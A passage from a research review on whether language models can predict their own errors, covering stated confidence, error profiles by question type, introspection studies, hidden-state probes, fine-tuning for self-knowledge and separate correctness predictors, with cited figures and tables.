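*MIRROR* is a preprint by a single author, and its text and tables sometimes disagree. The lowest value of the main measure is 7.4 points in the text but 10.2 in the table. Accuracy in the plain format ranges from 23.5% to 49.9% in the text but from 27.9% to 51.3% in the table. The text reports the larger test of combined tasks for 16 models, but the results table lists 12. The models are also fairly old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading proprietary one. The overconfidence on combined tasks is large enough that these discrepancies don't put it in doubt, but the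 exact figures are not safe to reuse.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

A researcher's wording might hide knowledge that a model has. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, looked to psychology for better questions. People judge a task by how much effort it takes and how able they feel, as well as by how confident they are. The researchers gave 12 text models questions from 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness, and finally its confidence.

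Effort and ability ratings usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, and higher effort ratings were a sign of a wrong answer. The emotional ratings added little. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 points, depending on the kind of model and task difficulty. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of seven ratings, chosen after seeing the results, can never do worse than confidence. But effort also generally added the most information when the researchers combined each rating with confidence, a comparison that doesn't depend on choosing the best rating for each model.

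Those ratings came after the answers. In a smaller test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to reflect before answering hard questions and let them decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer right. That accuracy rose to 35.2% when it first reflected on its confidence and to 39.4% when it first reflected on effort.

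The benefit varied a lot between models. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9% when it reflected on effort, and to 53.4% when it considered effort, ability and confidence together. Gemini 3.0 Flash rarely declined to answer, so its accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% whatever it reflected on. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than without reflection.

Ratings of effort best predicted mistakes on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were more often the best predictors when the model had to recall a fact. Even with the best rating for each type of task, mistakes in recall were easier to predict. A warning based on a model's own ratings would therefore miss more errors in long calculations than in factual questions.

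All of this concerns single questions rather than whole types. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Kim and Moon's request but ask "how much effort would these questions take?" instead of "what percentage would you get right?", then compare the resulting ranking of types with the model's actual accuracy on them.

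## Does a model know its own weaknesses or only what is hard for all models?

A model can state an accurate error profile without knowing anything about itself, because the profile may reflect only what is hard for all models. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to separate this shared difficulty from the model's own weaknesses.

### How much of a weakness is shared?

For their 27 open models, Kim and Moon split the variation in accuracy across the 11 scored question types into three parts. Differences in difficulty between types accounted for 44% of it, and differences in overall accuracy between models for 36%. The remaining 20% came from models doing better or worse on particular types than those two averages predict. If we ignore overall accuracy, about 69% of the variation between types is shared across models and 31% is specific to individual models.

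The model-specific part of the variation in accuracy is mostly real. Its standard deviation is 6.5 points, whereas sampling noise from the limited number of questions would produce only about 1.6 points if all models had the same strengths.

Knowing which questions are hard for all models is enough to decide which answers to check, and a user can learn this from other models' results without asking the model. When Kim and Moon's open models made predictions about themselves, those predictions matched the general order of difficulty in only 46% of pairs, compared with 60% for their predictions about "a typical vision-language model". The models therefore had some knowledge of what is generally difficult that they didn't apply to themselves.

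Difficulty that two models share gives no reason to choose one over the other. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of two models with similar overall accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on anatomy and GPT-5.4 on contract law. If those gaps held up on more questions, a medical school and a law firm should choose different models. A profile based only on shared difficulty and overall accuracy would rate the two models almost equally on both subjects. The same problem arises when one model hands off a question to another, which helps only if the second model does better on it.

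### Removing what other models explain

To test whether predictions contain anything specific to a model, Kim and Moon used a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. They calculated it for each model in four steps:

1. Average the other open models' accuracy on each question type.
2. Find the straight line that best predicts the model's own accuracy from that average, and record how far above or below the line the model falls on each type. These distances are the *remainders*.
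3. Do the same for the accuracy the model predicted for itself.
4. Correlate the two sets of remainders across the 11 types.

A model scores above zero if its predictions tend to be relatively high on question types where its accuracy is relatively high. A model scores zero if its predictions only follow the average of the other models, or if it gives every type the same number. Adding 20 points to every prediction doesn't change the score.

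The table shows the calculation for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Accuracies and predictions are percentages, and remainders are in percentage points.

| Question type | Accuracy | Other models' average | Accuracy remainder | Prediction | Prediction remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large photos | 76 | 66 | +8 | 82 | −4 |
| Reading text | 81 | 72 | +6 | 98 | +13 |
| Counting | 77 | 71 | +3 | 87 | +1 |
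| Distance in three dimensions | 87 | 80 | +2 | 80 | −4 |
| Relative depth | 89 | 84 | 0 | 82 | −1 |
| Reasoning about charts | 76 | 73 | −1 | 85 | 0 |
| College-level questions | 57 | 58 | −2 | 88 | +1 |
| Reading values from charts | 69 | 69 | −3 | 88 | +3 |
| Attributes of objects | 76 | 76 | −4 | 83 | −1 |
| Spatial relations | 88 | 86 | −4 | 80 | −3 |
| Visual mathematics | 52 | 57 | −5 | 82 | −6 |

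On visual mathematics, both remainders are negative. GLM did worse than expected from the other models' results, and its prediction was low compared with its other predictions, although still too high. On small details in large photos, the remainders have opposite signs because GLM did unusually well but its prediction was relatively low.

The correlation between the two columns of remainders is +0.33. Nearly all of it comes from reading text, where both remainders are large and positive. On the other ten types, agreements and disagreements roughly cancel out. With so few types, one good guess can produce a fairly high score, so the average over many models is more informative than any single result.

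For the 26 open models, that average was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Fourteen models scored above zero, compared with about 13 expected by chance. When Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with other models' predictions about themselves, the average fell to −0.01. The difference of 0.13 has an interval from −0.002 to +0.263, which only just includes zero.

With four other sets of example questions, the average score was only +0.02 to +0.05, and it was −0.06 when the models rated all 13 types in one prompt. If the models knew their weak types, the score shouldn't depend this much on which examples are in the prompt, so a larger study may not confirm even weak self-knowledge.

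The models also failed an easier test, which was to predict whether they were relatively better at perception or at reasoning, compared with the other models. This difference accounts for about half of the model-specific variation. Only 14 of the 26 models predicted it correctly, again about what chance would give.

A simpler method would be to subtract the other models' average accuracy from both the model's actual accuracy and its predicted accuracy, then correlate the differences. This can show self-knowledge where there is none, because the same average is subtracted from both. Kim and Moon found that predicting the same accuracy for every question type would give a correlation of +0.18 for one model and +0.34 for another.

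### Comparing yes-or-no confidence between models

In their study of yes-or-no confidence, mentioned earlier, Moran and Mark Whiting looked for model-specific knowledge in 20 text models. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and each model gave its yes or no before attempting the question.

Two models can agree about which questions are harder and still give different answers, because one says yes more readily. Moran and Whiting treated each reply as the result of applying a cut-off to a hidden scale of confidence, and estimated how many scales were needed to explain all the models' replies. On general knowledge, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models seemed to judge difficulty from the same features of a question and to differ mainly in their cut-offs. No single scale dominated on the mathematics and programming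 benchmarks, but the method's assumptions failed there, so Moran and Whiting treated those results as exploratory.

A shared scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because the models also tend to get the same questions right. One scale explained about 68% of the variation in which general-knowledge questions they answered correctly. The more direct test is to compare two models on questions where they disagree about their own ability, for example by checking whether Claude does better than Gemini on questions that Claude says it can answer and Gemini says it can't.

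Moran and Whiting found almost no connection between being more confident than another model and doing better than it. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, averaged 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH.

Even these small values mostly have another explanation. If a weak model answers "no" more often than a strong one, the difference in their confidence will match the difference in their results, even if neither can predict which particular questions it will get wrong. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, where it came from pairs of a reasoning and a non-reasoning model. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before stating their confidence.

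The average of all the models' confidence also predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence did. The average did better in six of seven combinations of model and benchmark and almost tied in the other, even though the researchers had asked the model itself 20 times. On general knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku's own replies gave an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average.

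Yes-or-no answers could hide a model's slight awareness of its own weaknesses, because it might say yes both to a question where it would put its chances at 55% and to one where it would put them at 95%. The test also covers individual questions, while an error profile covers types of question. A model might be able to identify trigonometry as a weakness without being able to predict which trigonometry problems it will miss.

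However, such a model should say no to trigonometry questions more often than other models do, which would create a relation between confidence and results on a benchmark with mixed subjects. On MMLU-Pro, which has mixed subjects, the relation also disappeared once the models had similar accuracy. This is therefore evidence against models knowing which types of question they get wrong, though it is less direct than Kim and Moon's.

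### Can one model predict another's mistakes?

If a model has special knowledge of its own weaknesses, it should predict its mistakes better than a different model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each model to predict which MMLU questions it would get right and, separately, which ones the other would get right.

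When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. This is probably because Qwen more often knew the right answer and so could recognise a wrong one from either model. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, while Llama gets 78.3%.

The researchers then hid the answers, so the predictor had to judge from the question alone. Llama and Qwen were now about equally good at predicting Llama's success, and about equally good at predicting Qwen's. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, while Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

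These percentages are limited evidence because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. Two predictors that had learned only Llama's overall accuracy would also tie, so the comparison might miss a small advantage in predicting one's own mistakes. Xiao and colleagues report similar results without training and for other models, which makes a large advantage unlikely.

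Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that similar predictions could also come from different sources of information. They used probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on its *hidden states* (the numbers it computes internally while reading the question). They then tried to predict the same model's success from another model's hidden states. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered questions from three factual and two mathematical datasets.

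Across all the questions, a probe generally predicted a model's success no better from that model's own states than from another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict Qwen's success fairly well by detecting whether Llama would succeed.

Ashuach and colleagues next tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's states did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, its own states still had no advantage. The factual advantage grew in the later stages of the models' processing, which would fit each model retrieving the particular facts it has stored.

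Choosing questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. A probe that uses Llama's hidden states to predict whether Qwen will succeed may have learned to detect signs that Llama will succeed, because the two models usually succeed together. On the chosen questions, those signs predict that Qwen will fail. The 5% gap may therefore overstate how much Qwen's states reveal about Qwen. But this explanation requires Llama's states to contain information specific to Llama, so it still implies that hidden states contain some model-specific information.

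### Evidence for limited self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use with animals, to avoid relying on what models state about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then chooses whether to answer each question itself or give it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

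Many of the 17 models did this to some extent. Ackerman compared their decisions with the results of an earlier test on the same questions, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's subject and length. The partial correlation was at most 0.3. For models that return answer probabilities, he also compared their decisions with how widely the probabilities had been spread over the options. That correlation was close to 0.5 for the best model, and newer models generally did better.

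The models also relied on misleading features of the questions, which made up almost 30% of the features that clearly influenced their decisions. For example, several models passed more of the questions with numerical answers to the teammate, although they were better than average at those. A model could include this kind of mistaken belief in a self-reported profile. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its knowledge well enough for the team to outscore both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

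Ackerman controlled for how hard a question looks, but not for how other models did on it. If all models are uncertain about an obscure fact for the same reason, passing the question on still counts as evidence of metacognition in this test. The study gives good evidence that models can act on an internal sign of difficulty, but doesn't show how much of that sign is specific to each model.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, and trained GPT-4o on the same data to predict those features of Llama's replies. On new kinds of prompt, Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. When both models predicted GPT-4o's replies instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama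 36.6%, so the advantage wasn't simply due to one model being better at the task. More training examples didn't close the gap.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new replies 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. A model repeating memorised facts about itself would have matched its old replies more often.

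Binder and colleagues mention "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" as something a model might learn by introspection, even if nobody had ever graded its answers. But their experiments tested whether a model can predict its own answers, which is easier because it doesn't require knowing whether those answers are right. For example, a model might compute internally that it would answer 152,694 to 317 × 482, and correctly predict that its answer would be even. It could do this without knowing that the right answer is 152,794.

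The advantage also disappeared on some tasks. When Llama predicted whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, it was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Models also couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a short reply by working it out internally, which would be impossible for a whole story. Working out the answers to a hundred unseen questions of some type this way would also be impossible.

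### Replies to the positive findings

Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it simply because the two models are so different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) removed this difference by comparing very similar models, such as two versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, then asked it which was grammatical.

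If a model could consult its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this pattern predicted. But these models hadn't been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. Both studies could be right if models need training to introspect in this way.

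Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue for a stricter definition of introspection. They accept that a model working out its own reply has information an outsider lacks, but they consider this normal computation and reserve the term for cases in which a model represents something about its own internal state. They also re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. A simple classifier given only the words of the input did as well or better, so the models hadn't needed access to their hidden states.

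The usefulness of an error profile depends more on its accuracy than on how introspection is defined. A model that reliably predicted its weak question types by silently attempting a few questions would be just as useful as one that introspected in the strict sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* matters more here for its warning that good predictions may be based entirely on the question.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) challenges the negative view. It introduces a benchmark for introspection and concludes that leading models have special access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond. It also reports that this ability doesn't carry over easily from one model or task to another. Like *Looking Inward*, the paper concerns what a model would say, not whether the answer would be correct.

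### The answer probability reveals more than the model states

So far, the evidence that models know which question types they are specifically weak on is thin. Kim and Moon found that the probabilities a model gave its answers to five ungraded questions of each type were a better source of this information than the model's own predictions. For each answer, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time, so that a long answer wouldn't score lower just for having more tokens. They then averaged the scores of the five answers and used that average in place of the model's prediction in the partial correlation.

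The score rose to +0.26 (interval +0.18 to +0.34) and was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. Two proprietary models also return these probabilities, and the table compares their scores with the open models' average.

| Source of the profile | Open models | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stated before answering | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per type | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
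| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

The signal seems to be specific to each model. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the result doesn't come from some questions looking hard to models in general. Differences in answer length don't explain it either. Measuring probability and accuracy on separate halves of the questions hardly changed the score, which rules out both measures reflecting the same lucky or unlucky questions.

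A model's answer probability also tracked how much its accuracy fell when the images had a lower resolution. Kim and Moon tested this on the 16 models that process less information when an image is smaller. The model's own probabilities scored +0.23, while other models' probabilities again scored −0.01.

These relations are still weak. A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in the accuracy remainders, and the model-specific part is only a fifth of the variation in accuracy. The answer probability did better than the stated predictions for only 17 of the 26 models, and four of the six proprietary models in the study didn't provide it. But the answer probability needs no grading, so it could help with new types of question that have no graded test.

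The confidence a model stated after each answer scored only +0.13, about the same as predictions made beforehand.

### Why a model may not report what it computes

At each step of a reply, the software picks one token and adds it, without its probability, to the text the model reads at the next step. The answer "B" therefore looks the same in that text whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

Some trace of the difference may survive, because later steps can use the internal computations behind earlier ones. Ackerman likewise suggests that models may have access to an earlier signal related to the final probabilities. But to report its confidence, a model has to turn that trace into a suitable word or number, and learning to continue human text probably gives it little practice at this. When a person writes "I'm 90% sure", the number describes the writer's confidence, not that of a model learning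 to predict the sentence.

A signal can also track a model's weaknesses without being a belief about them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sentiment. The model uses its hidden states to do this, but nobody concludes that it is observing them. Similarly, a model can assign lower probabilities to its answers about charts without representing that it is bad at charts.

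Sometimes the missing information appears in the text a model writes. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on the question and the reasoning a model wrote before giving its yes or no. The classifier counted features such as hedging words and signs of self-correction. On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the model's own repeated judgement. On legal questions, for example, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash's own judgement. Using the question alone gave 0.66, so part of the gain came from the question, but the reasoning also contained signs of doubt that the yes or no didn't reflect.

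A model may have no information about its own weaknesses before it attempts any questions. Kim and Moon trained probes on three models' hidden states, taken just before each model stated its accuracy on a question type. The probes found no reliable sign of model-specific weaknesses, though they were trained on only about 23 types and could have missed a weak signal. If the result holds, models fail to predict their weak types in advance because they lack the information, whereas afterwards they have it but can't put it into words.

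As a first attempt to fix the second problem, Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after seeing five of its earlier answers, which weren't marked right or wrong. On degraded images, its stated accuracy tracked the drops specific to it more closely than when it was trained on other models' results. But another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did about as well after being trained to read the same answers. On types of question, neither model's stated accuracy showed the signal found in the answer probabilities.

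## Does a record of past errors teach a model its weak question types?

The models in the last two sections mostly judged themselves without a record of their past graded answers. Such a record could help as part of the prompt, as training data for the model, or as training data for a separate program that predicts when the model will be wrong.

The answer depends largely on whether the record covers the question type. If it includes fifteen graded questions about charts, anyone can count the errors, but if it includes no chart questions, the model would have to infer from its results on other types that charts are a weakness.

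### Graded answers in the prompt

Kim and Moon asked their 26 open models to predict their accuracy on each type of visual question again, this time after reading a record of 2, 5 or 15 questions of that type that they had already answered. The record gave each question, the model's answer, whether it was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong. Without a record, the predictions were off by 22.0 percentage points on average. The table shows the average error with a record. The last column shows the error of a simple rule that uses the success rate in the record as its prediction.

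| Past answers per type | Grades shown | Grades hidden | Only the number correct shown | Rule: repeat the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 8.7 |

Given 15 graded answers, 25 of the 26 models predicted more accurately than they did without a record. Most of the improvement came from the grades, since the same answers without grades lowered the error only to 18.8 points.

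The models mostly repeated the success rate in the record as their prediction. A single line giving the number of correct answers worked as well as 15 full entries, so seeing which questions they had missed gave the models no measurable advantage. Predictions that differed from the recorded success rate were usually higher, including 89% of them when the prompt gave only the number correct.

The models' predictions also changed in response to records that weren't theirs. When Kim and Moon presented another model's answers as the model's own, the prediction moved towards the other model's success rate by 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records. This happened with all 26 models. A model therefore uses a record in the prompt as evidence, much as a person could, and doesn't seem to draw on any other information about itself.

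A smaller error doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned which types are weak. GLM-4.6V-Flash averages 75% over the 11 types. A profile that gave 75% for every type would be off by only 8.7 points on average, less than the typical model's error with 15 graded answers per type, but it wouldn't show which types are weaker than others.

A further test suggests that much of the improvement did come from learning the overall level. Kim and Moon mixed the records of all 13 types and removed the type names. With two answers per type, the mixed record reduced the error to 14.9 points, compared with 20.6 for the record of the relevant type alone. With 15 per type, the mixed record was only slightly worse, at 13.6 points against 12.3. A model could have picked out the relevant questions from the mixed record, but it could have improved this much without doing so.

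### Learning from failed contracts

A model might learn more from failures that carry a financial penalty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. It stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether it had succeeded. The prompt included all earlier contracts, submissions and results.

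The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every one. They ran 512 such series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

All the models were overconfident at the start. In a separate test on 1,140 Python tasks, with no record of past errors, every model also overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models made better predictions only in the Claude family.

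With experience, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident, accepted fewer contracts and earned much more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed close to zero. More capable models generally learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model's average estimate came down to the true figure of 50%.

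Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated confidence fell only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the share that a perfect forecaster would accept. A small drop in confidence can have a large effect because the models nearly always accepted contracts when their estimate was above a threshold and declined them otherwise. Every model's threshold was higher than even odds, which means they were all risk-averse. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but weren't the best possible because those estimates were too high.

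The higher profits don't show that the models had learned which tasks they would fail. The average profit per contract in dollars is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per contract. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 62% and 38%, it earns 12 cents, even though it may be no better at telling the two apart. Barkan and colleagues found that profits rose mostly because the models became more cautious. Between the first contract and the ninth, AUROC (how well confidence separates successes from failures) rose slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones.

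The instructions may also explain some of the added caution. They told the models that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future". A model could follow that advice without drawing its own conclusions from its failures.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about model-specific weaknesses. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with small changes for two models released later. To tell the two groups apart, a model needed only to recognize what is hard for every model. All the tasks involved writing Python functions, so there were no broad question types to learn about. A model also received results only for contracts it accepted, so a model that declined many contracts had a shorter record, with no results for the tasks it declined.

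Work in progress was a poor substitute for graded results in helping models predict their own success. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 multi-step software repairs and asked them to estimate their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on repairs they would complete, but they also gained confidence slowly on the others. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimate separated successes from failures clearly better than the first. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the rest.

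### Training on accuracy by type

A prompt can describe how a model did on a given question type, but a full error profile also needs predictions for untested types. Kim and Moon tried to teach three models to make these predictions by fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples). They divided their visual questions into 31 narrower types, such as counting objects that meet a condition, and also included 109 combinations of question and image condition, such as reading text at a given resolution. The models learned to state their measured accuracy on each type or combination, or to choose which of two they did better on.

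The researchers then tested each model only on question types left out of its training. For example, a model that predicted its accuracy on one sort of counting question had been trained without any counting questions. As a control, they trained each model on the results of a different model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths.

The table shows the results on the unseen types. A negative overestimate means that the model predicted too low an accuracy.

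| Model | Results used for training | Average overestimate, in points | Pairs in which it picked the harder type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 15.6 | 48% |
| | Its own | 2.3 | 53% |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash's | −7.5 | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 12.8 | 57% |
| | Its own | −0.9 | 48% |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash's | −9.1 | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | 14.8 | 50% |
| | Its own | 0.2 | 68% |
| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B's | 7.6 | 52% |

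Training the models on their own results almost eliminated their overconfidence, even on question types they had never seen. But Qwen and Gemma rated themselves too low after training on the results of the weaker GLM model, and GLM rated itself too high after training on the results of a stronger Gemma model.

The models did not learn to rank the unseen question types by difficulty. After training on their own results, they picked the harder type in 48% to 68% of pairs, compared with 94% to 96% for a ranking based on other models' average accuracy. Qwen and Gemma did better after training on GLM's results than on their own. There were only 109 pairs, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but none of the models came close to the ranking based on other models.

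That ranking is always wrong about pairs in which the model's own order is unusual, so self-knowledge could help most on those pairs. The models trained on their own results were right about them between 39% and 63% of the time.

GLM's partial correlation rose after it trained on its own results, but its own record can't have been the reason. The measure, described in the previous section, removes what other models' results explain. It rose from about 0 to +0.36 with GLM's own results, and to +0.40 when GLM learned instead from Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which tends to be strong where GLM is weak. Without this control, the first rise would look like new self-knowledge.

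Results for image conditions were similar. The trained models picked the condition with lower accuracy in 66% to 70% of pairs, compared with 59% to 68% before training and 98% for the other models' average.

The failure may be due to how few facts a profile contains. Each round of training used about 1,600 prompts, but these covered only 21 to 25 types of question, each with one accuracy figure. That may be enough for a model to learn an average but not what the weak types have in common. The training method could also be a cause. Kim and Moon point to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), in which Park and colleagues taught models to judge whether they knew the answer to a single question. In that study, evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's weights and keep the helpful ones, worked better than the standard method Kim and Moon used. Nobody has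 reported using evolution strategies to teach a model to judge its accuracy on whole types of question.

### Training on single questions

Training on single questions provides far more examples. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and colleagues trained ten fairly small open models on datasets of about 10,000 to 100,000 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers then tested the models on topics not in the training data, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

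The correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy rose from almost zero (0.04) before training to 0.73 after. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the first figure is based on numbers the models stated in words and the second on a probe of their internal computations. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so a developer would need to keep the original model alongside the trained one.

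The predictions missed a particular kind of error, which makes the correlation of 0.73 less useful. The researchers compared the predictions with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. It equals 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option.

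Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases, so a predictor that follows consistency can't distinguish them.

On unfamiliar topics, predictions matched consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, their correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often predicted high accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted less than 25%, the score from random guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

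On arithmetic, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. The test topics there were much closer to the training topics, since they were calculations of intermediate difficulty. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

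The models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because a model can read it from its own computations on any question. They compare accuracy to what an outside observer learns from the model's results, which helps only with similar questions. If they are right, training can teach a model to recognize when it is unsure about a new topic, but not when it is confidently wrong.

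### A separate predictor

One model can predict another model's errors. Xiao and colleagues found no advantage in having a model predict its own success, as the previous section described, so they built *correctness models*, which estimate the chance that another model's answer is right. Each training example contained a question, a model's answer, and a grade. They made most of the correctness models by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 examples from each model it would judge.

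The researchers compared a predictor trained on one model's record with one trained on the pooled records of eight models. They also tried a method that needs no training. For each new answer, it finds the five most similar entries in the record and puts them in the prompt. This in effect creates a small question type around each new question. The table shows the predictors' AUROC on two models' answers to MMLU questions.

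| Predictor | Llama3.1-8B's answers | Gemma3-27B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a record | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B with five similar past answers | 0.785 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B without a record | 0.833 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B with five similar past answers | 0.862 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on that model's record | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.865 |

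The past answers helped the larger Qwen model but not the smaller one, so a predictor may need a certain level of ability to use them. They also cut the larger model's calibration error for Gemma from 17 points to 12. The trained predictors still had a much lower error, of 2 to 4 points.

Pooling the records improved predictions for all eight models, raising AUROC by 0.041 on average. It also helped with models whose records the predictor had never seen. For Phi-3-mini, the pooled predictor scored 0.876, and a predictor trained on the model's own record scored 0.853. For Qwen3-32B, the two scores were almost equal.

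A pooled record helps partly because it is eight times as long, and partly because much of what a predictor learns from it applies to every model. Xiao and colleagues showed this second point by removing the name of the model under test from a version of the predictor that saw only the question and the chosen option. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, which was still higher than the 74.5% of a similar predictor trained on one model's record.

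Much of the predictors' success also came from judging the answers, using Qwen's knowledge of the subject and the answers' wording. This helps a user decide whether to trust an existing answer, but an error profile has to work from the question alone. When the researchers hid the answers, the pooled predictor was only about 2 points more accurate than the single-record one.

The pooled predictor's confidence was less reliable on a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC of 0.896 and 0.895). But its calibration error was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Xiao and colleagues reduced the error to 3.1 points by grading 5% of the TriviaQA answers, about 700 examples, and fitting a curve that converted the predictor's confidence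 into the actual share of correct answers. AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the curve didn't change how well the confidence levels ranked the answers.

The researchers also tested whether better predictions would let a system answer more questions while keeping its error rate within a set limit. In *selective prediction*, a system withholds the answers it considers least reliable. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With Llama3-70B's answers and a 5% risk limit, the pooled predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. Llama's own confidence was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of 0.584, so the 10.8% gain over the single-record predictor better measures what pooling adds.

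### Agents that predict their own failure

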